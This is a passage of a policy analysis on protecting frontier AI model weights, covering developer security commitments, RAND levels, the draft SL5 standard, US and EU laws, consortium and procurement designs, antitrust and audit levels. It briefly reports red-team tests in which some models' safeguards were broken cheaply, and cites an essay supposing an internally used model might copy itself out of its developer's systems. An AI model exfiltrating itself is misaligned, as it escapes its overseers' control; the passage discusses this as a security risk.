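| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Recommended RAND levels that rise with capability, from SL2 for several kinds of misuse to SL4 for automating AI research |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Security controls for models with "High" capability, and a halt to development at "Critical" until suitable controls exist |
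| Meta | Access only for a small group of staff, with protection against hacking, once a model becomes dangerous enough |
| xAI | Security sufficient to stop a motivated attacker that is not a state |

Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to compare with other standards because it uses RAND's scale. The company recommends its levels for the whole industry and argues that one developer's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. Anthropic and xAI name the attackers they mean to stop, so an auditor would at least know what to assess. Meta's limit on access is more concrete, though its framework doesn't specify how many people may have access.

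Outsiders can already test some of the developers' other promises. In July 2026 FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Google belongs to the Forum and xAI doesn't, so membership didn't guarantee strong safeguards. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that at least one developer already used, so the others will find it hard to argue that the defences are impractical.

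Nobody can test the protection of weights in this way. Breaking into a developer's servers without permission is a crime, and an outsider who buys access to a model learns almost nothing about who can copy its weights. With the developer's cooperation, an auditor could count the people who have access to the weights or check that a particular control works. A promise to stop a class of attackers is much harder to test. The absence of a known theft doesn't prove that the developer has kept the promise, because a competent thief might leave no trace.

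Independent audits are therefore important, but they are one of the weaker parts of the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. It credited Anthropic for committing to third-party audits.

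A rule that applied only from the day a model is released would also miss earlier risks. A company may use a new model internally for months before selling it, and the file is just as valuable to a thief during that period. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from June 2026, argues that developers' security has not kept up with the models they use internally, and that such a model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

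### Turning RAND's levels into controls

RAND described the measures that each security level would need but didn't write tests to show whether a company had them. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has begun to write a formal standard for the highest level. It says its technical group has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre companies. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, also lists chip suppliers among the participants.

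Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in March 2026, and the Task Force updated it in June. It contains 43 controls in ten families. The standard is an *overlay* on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US government's standards agency. An overlay lists only the additions and changes to an existing catalogue, so a company that already uses NIST's controls can see what else it would have to do.

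The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a developer that wants SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029 would have to start planning them now. You can't easily add shielding to a finished data centre or replace its chips with ones from a trusted supply chain. According to this version, SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards, but the detailed mapping is left to later versions. A company could therefore implement all 43 controls and still fall well short of SL5.

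The SL5 Task Force's draft also lets each organisation designate the capability thresholds above which a model is "covered" and therefore protected. The first version of CIP-002 gave power companies similar freedom, and most of those that answered NERC's survey listed nothing as critical. This freedom is reasonable in a voluntary draft, since a company that volunteers for SL5 presumably wants the protection. In a binding standard, it would give developers a reason to set the thresholds high.

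SL5 is also an ambitious starting point for a consortium. A first binding standard would more plausibly aim at SL3, because ordinary auditors have some experience checking defences against criminals and insiders. Someone would still have to turn RAND's SL3 list into requirements with test procedures, as the PCI council has done for card data.

NIST does not appear to have published a standard devoted to protecting frontier weights. Its 2024 guide to secure software development for generative AI, SP 800-218A, recommends protecting weights from unauthorised access and alteration, but doesn't define levels of protection. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems, including one for AI developers. When Mitch and colleagues sketched a mandatory regime that year, they referred to NIST standards "if developed". The SL5 group's current projects include work with NIST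 and the developers on voluntary standards, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

Security vendors are writing standards too. In September 2026 OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves cryptographically that it meets conditions the developer has approved. A separate system, the key broker, checks the proof before releasing the decryption key.

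OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on real servers, but the 91 tests in its public suite are less demanding. They use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). They show that the software follows its own rules, but checking whether the hardware is secure would take a separate test. The broker also can't tell when an attacker is using a genuine key extracted from a chip. An assessor who accepted the 91 passes as proof of protection would make much the same mistake as an acquirer that relied on a clean scan.

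### What the law already requires

Several laws now cover the security of weights. They differ mainly in how much they leave to the developer.

| Law | In force | Duty concerning weights | Who chooses the level of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework that covers weight security, and follow it | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | The developer |
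| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027 | Adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access | The law requires protection, apparently without a measured level |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Ensure adequate cybersecurity, which a code of practice explains in detail | The developer, above a minimum for companies that sign the code |

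SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. It must follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

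This gives a company's promises legal force but lets the company write them. A developer that promises two-person approval for every copy of its model weights breaks the law if it skips an approval, while one that promises only "appropriate controls" can do much less and still comply. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep frameworks vague. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under SB 53, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to tell the state that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model.

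Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes a duty to adopt safeguards, which goes further than publishing a plan. But "safeguards" could mean anything from a password to a guarded vault. Unless regulators or courts decide what is enough, two developers with very different security could both say they comply.

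The European Union comes closest to setting a required level of security. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

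Under that chapter, a developer sets a *security goal* that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, roughly the SL3 group. An appendix lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as keeping a register of every device and location that holds them, encrypting them and regularly reviewing who has access. A signatory can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, much as PCI DSS allows.

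METR (2025) included the main measures in a template for company frameworks, along with an exemption for models that are less capable than an openly available one. The exemption is sensible because a thief could download the better model instead. A later version of the template from METR (2025) draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and has placeholders for companies to fill in. METR warned that it didn't consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could use much of it to write a respectable public document without improving its security.

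The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Testing a model doesn't reveal who can copy its weights, so the Commission will have to rely heavily on documents and on audits by others.

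The code's appendix is probably the best text for a consortium to start from. Five of the Forum's six members have already accepted it, it names specific measures, and a regulator can act against a signatory that ignores them. But it has no step-by-step tests for auditors, so a consortium would have to add them.

### One control, written three ways

Most of these texts include some limit on who can copy weights. The wording below illustrates how such a limit could develop from a promise into something an assessor can check.

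| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Promise | We limit access to our model weights to staff who need it. |
| Auditable requirement | No person, program or AI agent may copy a covered model's weights out of a registered system unless two administrators from different teams approve. The company logs every request and reviews the access list every 90 days. |
| Outcome | Ten experienced professionals with $1 million, several months and the help of one ordinary employee cannot obtain a usable copy of the weights. |

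A company could keep the promise with four people on the access list or with 4,000, because it decides who needs access.

An assessor can test the second version by comparing the access list with staff records, asking to see both approvals for 30 copies chosen from the log, and trying to copy a dummy file from an account without approval. The рule covers programs and AI agents as well as staff because software handles weights far more often than people do. It can still fail if the company has forgotten to register an old backup, or if two busy administrators approve every request without reading it.

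The outcome uses the attacker from RAND's SL3 row and lets the developer choose the method, so it wouldn't become outdated when better methods appear. Developers could test it by hiring a team as capable as that attacker and letting it try, but this is slow and expensive. A few tests also don't prove much, because if three independent attempts all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

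A narrower outcome, such as a limit on how much data can leave each day, is easier to measure. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware around them lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 200 days to remove the whole file, even with the help of both administrators, though less if the thief compressed the weights. Such a low limit is possible because the answers sent to customers take up far less space than the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data in this way. An assessor could test the limit in an afternoon by trying to exceed it. A first standard could sensibly combine the limit with two-person approval, because the limit would give the company months to notice a theft that its administrators had approved.

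## Whether a frontier consortium could bind developers by contract

Visa and Mastercard wrote security rules for merchants, who accepted them because they needed to take cards. A *frontier consortium*, meaning a body of frontier developers that writes shared security rules, would instead have to bind its own members. A merchant that leaves the card system loses its card sales, but a developer could leave a consortium and keep selling its models.

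The electricity industry offers a closer precedent. After the 1996 blackouts, some utilities in the western United States signed agreements that exposed them to fines, but these bound only the utilities that signed. Developers could write a similar contract and make it expensive to leave. Each member might deposit $200 million with a trustee, forfeit part of it for failing to fix a serious fault, and give a year's notice before resigning. A court might refuse to enforce the forfeit if it looked like a punishment, and card fines are open to the same challenge. Getting signatures would be harder still, because the developer with the worst security would have the most to lose by signing, even though the others would need its signature most.

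### RAND's design for a consortium

Mitch and colleagues sketch what such a body might look like and call it the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization. Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to accept its decisions. It would have four main parts:

- A standards committee writes the requirements, drawing on NIST's catalogue of controls and RAND's work on protecting weights.
- A credentialing committee accredits the auditors.
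- A compliance committee reads the audits and decides who gets a certificate.
- A neutral panel settles disputes between developers and auditors.

Developers, outside security experts and non-voting government officials would sit on the committees. A developer would register a model and assess itself, and an outside auditor would then check the assessment. If the compliance committee approved, the model would go on a public register. The developer would then have to report security incidents and significant changes to the model, either of which could lead to another audit.

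A developer that violated the standard would first get a deadline to fix the violation. If it missed the deadline, the consortium could suspend or withdraw its certificate and publish a summary of the violations. The neutral panel is a clear improvement on the card system, where the restaurant Cisero's had nobody independent to appeal to.

Mitch and colleagues nevertheless rate the design "medium-low" for both security and likely compliance. They rate a scheme based on federal purchasing "medium" for both, and only self-regulation scores lower. They reason that developers would have little reason to join except reputation, so the consortium would have to keep its requirements light to attract members. Competition, including from foreign developers, would still discourage some companies. But industry experts may know which controls achieve the most for the money, and companies that helped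 write the rules may take them more seriously.

These ratings are judgements about a hypothetical organisation, but they seem fair. Heartland kept processing cards even after Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies. A developer that lost its certificate might suffer little more than bad publicity.

Consumer law would add a little pressure. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an FTC investigation in which the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. A developer that advertised a certificate after letting its controls lapse could face a similar inquiry, but one that left the consortium and stopped advertising the certificate would face much less risk.

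### Who could insist on a certificate

The certificate would matter more if an organization that developers depend on refused to deal with any developer that lacked it. The card networks were well placed to do this because few merchants could manage without them, the banks that bore much of the fraud were their members, they could require a forensic investigation, and they didn't compete with the merchants. The table shows how far these four conditions hold for six possible points of control over developers.

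| Point of control | Can developers do without it? | Does it bear losses from stolen weights? | Can it verify security? | Does it compete with developers or own part of them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud suppliers | Not easily, if they rent their computers | Few, except through investments | Partly | The largest do both |
| Chip suppliers | Not for long | Few | Barely, after delivery | Some do |
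| Large customers | Any one of them, yes | Few | Only through audits | Mostly not |
| Insurers | Yes | Only what the policy covers | Through audits | Generally not |
| Investors | Not while they need new money | Yes, in the value of their shares | Partly, before they invest | They own part by definition |
| Federal agencies as buyers | Yes, at a cost | Yes, through harm to national security | Yes, with their own experts | Not competitors |
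| Card networks over merchants, for comparison | Rarely | Yes, through their member banks | Through assessors and investigators | No |

Cloud suppliers come closest to being able to bind developers by contract. They run the machines that hold many developers' weights, so they can restrict who enters the building and cap how much data leaves the network. But they can't tell whether two of a developer's administrators read each other's requests before approving them. The threat of refusing service is serious because moving a large training operation to another supplier would probably take months.

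But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which make up half the membership of the Frontier Model Forum, all sell cloud computing and build their own models. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A cloud company that cut off a developer it partly owned would damage its own investment, and one that cut off a competitor would look as though it was using security as an excuse. Google would also be checking itself, since it trains its models in its own data centres.

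*Chip suppliers* have less leverage. A developer always needs the next generation of chips, but the chips it already has keep working even if the supplier objects to its security. The supplier normally can't see what runs on them. A thief would also need chips to run a stolen model, so a theft might not cost the chip maker anything.

*Large customers* can insist on security terms, and many already do. But a bank that buys access to a model mainly wants the developer to protect the bank's own data, and someone could steal the weights without touching those data. The bank would be asking for a certificate to prevent harm to other people. It might still ask, because adding a line to a purchasing questionnaire takes almost no effort. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this pressure doesn't reach every developer, because some, such as Safe Superintelligence,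 give little priority to selling to businesses or even to releasing a model.

*Insurers* would have a good reason to inspect a developer's security if they had to pay for a theft. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are starting to exclude AI-related harm from ordinary policies, while others sell cover designed for it. They expect insurance to be most useful for the everyday risks of running AI systems, because the risks of developing frontier models are too uncertain to price well. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has a standard called AIUC-1, but it covers the AI agents that businesses sell and use rather than the protection of a frontier model's weights.

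Even a willing insurer might not have enough influence over developers. Suppose it estimated a 2 percent chance of theft each year and an insured loss of $500 million, for an expected cost of $10 million a year. A developer that halved the risk might save about $5 million a year on its premium, which wouldn't pay for much rebuilding of data centres. The insured loss would also exclude most of the harm to third parties unless a court was likely to hold the developer liable for it.

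*Investors* lose money directly if a theft makes the company less valuable, and they can ask questions before they invest. Their influence depends on timing and on how badly the company needs their money. When several funds compete to invest in the same developer, the one that asks for an intrusive security audit may lose the deal. Selling shares to the public doesn't necessarily help. Under the terms in Anthropic's filing for its share offering, its seven co-founders get 50.1 percent of shareholder votes and an independent trust can elect most of the board. As Lau and colleagues note, the company warned that public shareholders may have little say in major decisions.

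No candidate matches the card networks on every point. The ones developers need most are too closely involved with them, and developers could more easily do without the more independent ones. Several candidates could have more leverage together if they asked for the same certificate. The federal government is the obvious one to start, because it cares about theft and has experts who can investigate it.

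### How a federal purchasing clause would work

Mitch and colleagues' second design, SecureAI Authorization, would make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. It would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, and it wouldn't need an act of Congress. The White House budget office would issue a policy memo, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would then put a matching clause in contracts. A clause that protected weights might read:

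> The contractor shall protect every copy of the supplied model's weights, including copies used for training and research, at the authorised level. It shall report any unauthorised access within 72 hours. If the contractor misses a deadline for correcting a fault, the agency may stop placing new work.

To get authorised, a developer would go through these steps:

1. The FedRAMP office decides how much harm a compromised model could do, given how agencies would use it and how sensitive their data are.
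2. The developer chooses an accredited assessor, which tests its security.
3. The developer submits a security plan with the supporting documents.
4. The office grants an authorisation for a fixed period, such as two years.
5. The developer runs regular scans, reports incidents and undergoes a new assessment after a major update to the model.

If the developer didn't fix a fault in time, the office could suspend the authorisation, which would prevent new federal work. It could also revoke the authorisation and warn other agencies that use the model.

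The design has three tiers, based on the data the agency gives the model. A model that handles personnel or financial records would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3. Law enforcement and critical infrastructure data would require SL4, and secret intelligence or military data SL5. Basing the tiers on data makes sense for protecting the government from a tampered model, but less sense for preventing theft, because the same weights are worth just as much to a thief whether an agency uses the model to sort job applications or to plan a military operation. A scheme meant to prevent theft would set the tier by the model's capability.

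An agency that enforced the top tier now would probably find no model to buy, because the group writing the SL5 standard is working towards 2028 or 2029.

The clause covers "every copy" to address a gap in the present arrangements. Agencies can already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues note that the developers don't have to apply the full set of security controls to their own development systems. An agency's copy may therefore be well protected in a government cloud while the developer keeps the same weights on less secure systems. The design repeats one mistake from PCI DSS by letting the developer pick its own assessor. The FedRAMP office could assign one instead.

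A developer could still decide that federal work isn't worth the trouble. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it was still fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk. It warned in the filing that the case could hurt its reputation whatever the outcome, but it evidently expected investors to buy the shares. Losing a large government customer can hurt a frontier developer without putting it out of business. Brundage and colleagues support audit requirements in government purchasing but think these are unlikely to be enough on their own, partly because some developers don't sell to agencies at all.

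### When excluding a rival breaks antitrust law

American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing between rivals, almost automatically. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Courts would normally apply this test to an agreement on how to encrypt model weights. An agreement to shut out a company that fails the standard is riskier, and the risk depends on what the company loses by being shut out.

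The Supreme Court considered an extreme case in *Radiant Burners* (1961). The American Gas Association had refused its seal of approval to a company's burner, and the company alleged that the association's members, including gas utilities, had refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Court held that this could be an illegal boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), by contrast, the Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the member needed to compete.

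Taking a developer off a public register looks more like the second case. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed through a consortium to deny it computing power, that would look like the first. The main legal obstacle to copying the card networks is that the sanctions strong enough to keep a developer in the consortium are also the most likely to be illegal.

A consortium could reduce the antitrust risk by only writing the standard and publishing the results, leaving each cloud company, insurer or customer to decide for itself whether to require a certificate. A company that sets its own terms faces much less risk than several rivals that set terms together, although a dominant company has less freedom and a court can infer an agreement from meetings followed by identical decisions. A federal agency that required the certificate as a buyer would raise much less difficulty, because its decision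 isn't an agreement between competitors.

Good intentions would not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a society had banned its members from competing on price, and the Supreme Court rejected its argument that cheap engineering would endanger the public. Rivals can also abuse the process of writing a standard. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Court refused antitrust immunity to a maker of steel conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit.

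The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason when a qualifying body develops a voluntary standard or uses it to assess products and companies. If the body notifies the authorities of its work in time, anyone who sues it successfully can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests, reach decisions by consensus, and offer due process and appeals. A club in which six developers had all the votes might not meet that test. RAND's design, with outside experts and a dispute panel, has a better chance. But the act doesn't protect the companies that take part, so members would still be liable for what they agreed among themselves.

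### What the agencies have said so far

Developers have less official guidance on these questions than they did a few years ago. Guidelines from 2000 described how the FTC and the Justice Department would judge collaborations between competitors, and they included "safety zones" for businesses, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they failed to address technologies such as AI, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. In 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible replacements. The FTC's list of topics the new guidance might cover included "conditional dealing with competitors", which is close to what a consortium with sanctions would do.

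Several commenters said the uncertainty was already doing harm. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that the harm lay mostly in collaborations that companies never start. It cited an analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 joint safety evaluation, which covered only models that were already public. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argued that policymakers already had the tools to reassure developers.

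In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026) described a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

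Some American policymakers were less hostile. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official wanted to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

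Most of this dispute is about agreements to slow AI development, which would limit what the companies offer their customers. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights would not limit those offerings. It would be unfortunate if developers held back from agreeing on security measures because they had asked for permission to agree on the pace of development. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

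The antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were asked about coordinated slowdowns, and they mostly opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance. One thought a standards body could work under current law. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several recommended a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan a company has described to it. A consortium would be wise to ask for one before writing any sanctions. A letter wouldn't stop a private lawsuit, but it would show that the members had disclosed what they were doing.

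### What auditors could certify

A certificate is useful only if the audit behind it is sound. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, and they include theft of model weights among the risks auditors should examine. Their cost estimates are very rough, and they assumed large investments soon after January 2026 when setting dates for the two highest levels.

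| Level | Length and cost | What it can find | What it can miss | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Concealment, and practice that differs from the documents | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Negligence and basic security failures | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
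| AAL-3 | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampered monitoring systems or hardware supply chains | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The cost of these audits shouldn't be an obstacle for developers that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model.

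The AALs measure how confident auditors are in their conclusions, while RAND's security levels measure how strong an attacker the company can stop. AAL-4 therefore doesn't prove that a company can keep out hostile states. An AAL-4 audit could establish with near certainty that a company has only SL2 security. A company might also have excellent defences that a three-week AAL-1 audit could do little to confirm.

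The two scales overlap on the hardest problem, which is that an intelligence service might tamper with a chip before it reaches the data centre. An AAL-3 audit could miss this even if the developer was completely honest. AAL-4 would include destroying samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think audits at that level would probably need government involvement, partly for access to national security information. Private auditors generally don't know the best methods of foreign intelligence services, so they can't design a fair test against them.

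Government specialists could help without running the scheme. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could test developers' defences under a voluntary partnership. The NSA already advises the industry, and in October 2026 it joined two other agencies in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents. But even NSA testers could show only that particular attacks had failed. For now, a consortium could credibly certify that a company has and uses the controls on the SL3 list, but not that it could defend itself against the most capable states, because no auditor can currently establish that.

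The auditors would also need to be independent of the developers. Brundage and colleagues note that people in other fields often start to worry when one client supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the Forum's six members, and charged them equally, would get nearly 17 percent of its fees from each. It would need other clients or another source of income. The consortium could collect dues, pay the auditors itself and assign them to members, so that no developer could shop around for a lenient one. The members would still be paying collectively, but this arrangement would remove the worst incentive in the PCI system.

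Auditors are themselves a security risk because they could leak what they inspect. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking auditors' backgrounds, having them work on the developer's premises, and dividing sensitive information among them. An audit of weight security rarely requires a copy of the weights, because the auditor can inspect the access records and test the controls with a dummy file.

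### The best case for trying it

A frontier consortium would have some advantages that the card networks lacked. PCI DSS has to work for a vast number of merchants, most of which assess themselves. The Forum has six members, so auditors could visit all of them every year. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of all six would cost about $6 million. Mitch and colleagues also expect the small number of companies to allow closer and better tailored oversight.

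The members also have some reason to care about one another's security. Thieves who sold cheap access to a stolen model could take customers from every developer. Brundage and colleagues add that an incident at a weak company can damage the reputation of the whole industry. Developers don't share these risks equally, since one may gain customers when a rival suffers an embarrassing theft, but the risks are probably enough to get the members to begin talks.

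The strongest argument for a consortium is that it could move quickly. It wouldn't need a government review like the one that added a year to NERC's standard on monitoring inside networks. Five of the Forum's members have already accepted the European code's list of measures for protecting weights, and those five could plausibly turn part of the list into a first standard within a year. The political climate may help a little. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House in September, the day before news of the FTC's investigation.

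A realistic first contract would last three years, the period for which Forum members already promise funding. It would require SL3 controls, auditors chosen by the consortium, and publication of any serious fault that a member failed to fix on time. This would improve on six separate promises, and federal buyers could ask for the certificate without waiting for Congress. But a contract among the members would not bind xAI or Chinese developers, so a thief who found the members too well protected could target those companies instead.

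## Whether a law could give a frontier consortium's rules force

An act of Congress could bind every developer that trains or sells frontier models in the United States, including those that never signed a consortium's contract. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act is the natural model, because it lets an industry body draft standards and lets FERC make them mandatory. Congress could try the same with a frontier consortium, but it would have less to build on than when it enacted Section 215 in 2005, and court decisions limit how much power it can give a private body.

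### Who would write the rules

Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser, proposed copying NERC in an essay for CEPA, a policy institute, while California was debating SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Under his plan, an industry body, which could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, would write and enforce standards for AI developers, and a technically competent federal agency would oversee it. His argument was mainly political. SB 1047 originally proposed a state agency with power over developers, but lawmakers cut it back after the industry objected. By contrast, industry supported a Republican bill for a non-government body to write cybersecurity standards for water utilities. Covino expected developers to prefer no rules but to accept self-regulation as the lesser evil.

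In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA. FINRA is the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would provide most of the new body's funding, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The body would set the benchmark scores above which a model counts as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

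The compulsory part of this plan covers only what a model can do, so a developer could pass every test while keeping the weights on a poorly protected server. Hassabis lists strong internal cybersecurity and the vetting of key staff among the practices that the body would merely encourage.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Certification would protect a developer from *tort* claims (lawsuits for harm) over customers' misuse of its models. If a customer used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the customer but generally not the developer.

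That protection is worth little unless developers have reason to fear such lawsuits. It is also poorly suited to weight security, because a thief isn't a customer, so a developer whose weights were stolen would probably have no protection from claims over what the thief did with them. A private body could still require good security before certifying a developer.

Other proposals would have the government write the standards. Mitch and colleagues propose a mandatory design in which Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department. Its standards would aim to stop attacks even by hostile states. Developers would submit security plans, and the institute would inspect their sites, try to break into their systems and suspend operations if necessary. Mitch and colleagues rate the design "high" for both security and compliance, but expect it to put the heaviest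 burden on industry.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline from November, builds on how the government classifies nuclear hazards and dangerous pathogens. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check, among other things, that the safeguards protect models from theft. The outline specifies civil penalties only for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work.

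*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers "real input" into standards but leave the final text to a federal regulator. The regulator would hold each developer's safety framework to a federal minimum. However, the blueprint's five risk areas cover dangerous things a model might do or help someone do, not the theft of model weights.

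| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covino | An industry body | A federal agency | The industry body, with federal oversight |
| Hassabis | A standards body funded mostly by industry | The body, under federal oversight | Nobody at first, but models would later have to pass to enter the US market |
| Ball | Competing private bodies | The government authorises and oversees the bodies | The private bodies, by granting or refusing certificates |
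| Mitch and colleagues | A new federal institute | The institute | The institute |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Several federal agencies | The same agencies | Federal examiners, with penalties specified for defence AI |
| ARI | A federal regulator, with industry input | The regulator | The regulator, with courts reviewing emergency orders |

Only Covino's plan would give a frontier consortium the role that NERC has. Hassabis's body could take on a similar role if Congress added weight security to its duties.

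### The executive order and the bills

The federal government already reviews some frontier models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies set a classified threshold for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model exceeds the threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release to "trusted partners" such as critical infrastructure firms.

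The scheme is officially voluntary, but according to ARI, the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. In August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework for its reviews, and Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American models with published weights were exempt. By early December, the White House's Super Intelligence Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Developers therefore face pressure under rules they can't read, which is nearly the opposite of NERC's early years, when the rules were public but voluntary. A later president can also revoke the order.

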